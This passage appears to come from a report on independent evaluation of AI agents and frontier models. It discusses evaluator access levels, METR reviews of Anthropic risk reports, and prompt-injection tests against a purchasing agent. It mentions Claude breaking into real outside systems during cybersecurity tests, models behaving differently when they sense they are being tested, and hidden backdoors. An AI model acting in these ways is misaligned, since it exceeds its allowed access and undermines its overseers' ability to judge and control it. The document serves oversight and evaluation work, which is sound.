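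Anthropic has also set deadlines for outside evaluators, who had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

The time available limits how many tests an evaluator can run. If an evaluator can send the manufacturer's purchasing agent 50 hostile price lists a day, it can make 200 attempts in four days. Even if all of them fail, the upper limit is still the 1.5% calculated earlier. Twenty days would be enough for 1,000 attempts, which would lower the limit to 0.3% if they all failed.

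A short deadline also makes the tests worse. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. They fall back on public benchmarks and familiar prompts, which a seller can easily prepare for. A clean result after four days is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear from the number of attempts.

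Longer tests have a drawback for frontier models, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release a version the evaluators didn't test. This matters less for an agent already on sale. A purchasing agent can go without a score for its first three weeks, but a model that might help someone build a biological weapon needs testing before anyone can use it. The agent's developer would still have to keep the tested version available until the evaluator finished.

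Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. That may be true of frontier models, but large buyers of ordinary agents also have some power. A manufacturer, for example, can refuse any agent whose evaluator had less than 20 days to test it.

### Two scales for access

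The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the standards named in the Code.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a verdict can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model before release, including a version that doesn't refuse; its written reasoning; the system prompt and list of tools; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance that the model has no obvious weaknesses |
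| AL2 | Also further training of the model on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, and details of the company's own test methods | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations, the company's full test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 days | The most accurate assessment, including checks on the company's reported results |

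SecureBio's four days with Astra would not meet the time requirement for even AL1, which gives evaluators at least 20 business days. The proposal is not entirely consistent, because it also describes AL1 evaluators' time as insufficient for designing their own tests.

One kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. But token probabilities let an evaluator estimate a model's behaviour from fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short deadline. Extra documents don't help much when the deadline is short, because evaluators need time to read them.

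NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it. The Code sets more specific duties for companies that sign it. Charnock and colleagues read it as making AL1 the minimum access for frontier models, but they concede that it is open to interpretation. Both the Code and the proposed levels concern frontier models, so someone scoring a spare-parts agent would have to negotiate access by contract.

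*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

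Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An evaluator today can therefore say that an agent looks safe if the seller's records are complete and genuine, but generally can't confirm that they are. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Transluce and AIUC, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are frank about the limits of audits.

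The two scales measure different things, and a score issuer could use both. An evaluator might have excellent access to one purchasing agent but not know who at the company can change the agent's instructions overnight. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop holding, which they say can happen within days or weeks.

### What METR found when it saw more

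METR's reviews of Anthropic are a rare chance to see what private information adds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, covers the danger that its models might act against people's intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

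*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment for METR of Anthropic's argument that this risk is low, based on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

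How long a favourable verdict stays valid depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is evidence that access can change an evaluator's judgement, though their access was modest. They worked from a single document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing from the review. The reviewers didn't publish a separate verdict on the document's public version alone, so nobody can measure exactly how much the private examples changed their judgement.

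METR had far more access for its November assessment, including a private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

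Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, disputes how much METR's finding depended on inside access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that the private data changed their view. However, six weeks earlier Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup, compared with METR's figure of about two. On this view, a careful reader of public documents could have come close to METR's estimate.

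Anthropic redacted parts of the November assessment, including some of the findings that METR said most informed its conclusions about risk. METR's terms still let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An agent's seller could accept the same terms without revealing trade secrets.

Companies can give evaluators deep access without heavily redacting their findings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

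A request from an outside evaluator can be enough to expose a gap in a developer's own review. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

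This case supports both sides. Anthropic had every log and still overlooked an incident until it had to prepare the files for someone else. But few outsiders could have searched 481 million transcripts, and METR would have had trouble asking for records that Anthropic had overlooked.

### Whether staff can talk to evaluators

Logs record what an agent did, but an evaluator often needs an employee to explain why a safeguard was off. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can speak to evaluators. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

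The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

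Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is an evaluator it invited. But whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will probably tell evaluators less, and the evaluators won't know what they missed.

Employees who leave can speak more freely, but usually too late to help with the test. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned the same week. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's essay as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson knew the product well and had helped present it to the public, a combination that worries critics of self-scoring.

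A seller of agents could reduce this risk by writing down before the test what its staff may discuss and with whom. It could also promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits, and let the evaluator report any question that staff weren't allowed to answer. This promise would be more credible if the contract let the evaluator publicly report any breach.

### What to ask the seller for

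The issuer of the purchasing agent's score mainly needs to know which product it tested, what that product could do and what happened during each attack. It doesn't need everything an AL3 evaluator would get.

| Material | Why the issuer needs it | Whether an anonymous buyer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier, and digital fingerprints of the instructions and tools | To tie each result to the version on sale | Seldom |
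| Full list of permissions, including optional ones | To judge how much a hijacked agent could spend or change | Only those the buyer's account offers |
| Hidden instructions and tool settings | To design attacks for this agent in particular | No |
| Logs of each tool call during the tests | To tell resistance from incompetence or luck | Usually only the final orders and messages |
| Records of past incidents and changes | To update the evaluation history | Only what the seller publishes |
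| A test account with high usage limits | To run enough attempts | No |

Customer privacy is a poor reason to withhold the tool logs. The issuer can place its own orders and request only the logs for those, which contain no other customer's data. Records of past incidents are harder to share because they involve real customers, but the seller could provide the date, type and cost of each incident without names.

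An anonymous purchase has a large advantage over a test copy from the seller because it gives the issuer what customers get. Suppose the issuer sends the same 1,000 attacks to both, and five succeed against the seller's copy but 20 succeed against the purchased agent. If the two were equally secure, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the seller would need to explain it. The cause could be innocent, such as a newer version on the test server, and the version records would help to confirm that.

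Buying anonymously may also make the agent behave more naturally. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching. An ordinary customer account with plausible orders gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested than a laboratory's test environment does. The attacks can still reveal the test, especially if 50 suppliers in a row try to steal money.

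Charnock and colleagues are sceptical of tests limited to the commercial product because safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough results. The objection about safeguards is weaker for trust scores, since the manufacturer will use the agent with its safeguards on, but it matters if they are easy to remove or the seller might loosen them later. The objection about usage limits applies fully. At 50 orders a day, the 1,000 attacks would take 20 days, during which the seller could update the agent.

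Buying an agent's services to test it works best as a check on a test done with the seller's cooperation. But the seller may forbid such testing in its terms of sale or sue the tester. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, provided auditors follow established practices. A marketplace could require every seller, including its own agent team, to accept such testing in order to be listed.

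### Two teams that can't see each other's work

When insiders and outsiders examine different evidence, it is hard to tell whether their scores differ because of access or bias. A better test would have both score the same agent without seeing each other's results. The nearest precedent is the review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report. But METR explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it had received a draft of the internal review, so the two verdicts weren't independent.

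Blind testing would also help to estimate how many faults both teams missed. If the seller's team finds n₁ faults, the outside team finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the inside team finds 30 faults in the purchasing agent and the outside team finds 20, with 12 in common. The inside team found 12 of the outside team's 20, or 60%, so its 30 faults are probably about 60% of all the faults, which would make the total about 50. Together the teams found 38, leaving about 12 undiscovered.

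If the outsiders had read the inside team's list first, they might have confirmed 18 of its faults and found only two new ones. The formula would then give a total of about 33, of which the teams had found 32. The agent would look almost fully examined because the outsiders had worked from the inside team's list. Even if neither team sees the other's list, the formula will underestimate the total if both tend to find the easy faults.

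A researcher could separate the effects of access and bias by randomly assigning several outside teams either four or 20 days to test the product, with or without the seller's logs and instructions. If teams with full access and 20 days found as much as the seller's own evaluators while the other teams found less, the seller's advantage would come from its information and time. If the teams with full access and 20 days reported serious faults that the seller's evaluators had found but played down, the evaluators' stake in the result would be the more likely explanation for the difference.

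To know which team was right, the researcher would need a list of known faults to check their reports against. An independent engineer could plant 20 faults in a copy of the agent, such as a tool that trusts any message claiming to come from the finance department, and count how many each team reported. The engineer would have to keep the faults secret from the seller's team as well, to avoid giving it an advantage. The count would cover only the kinds of fault the engineer had thought to plant.
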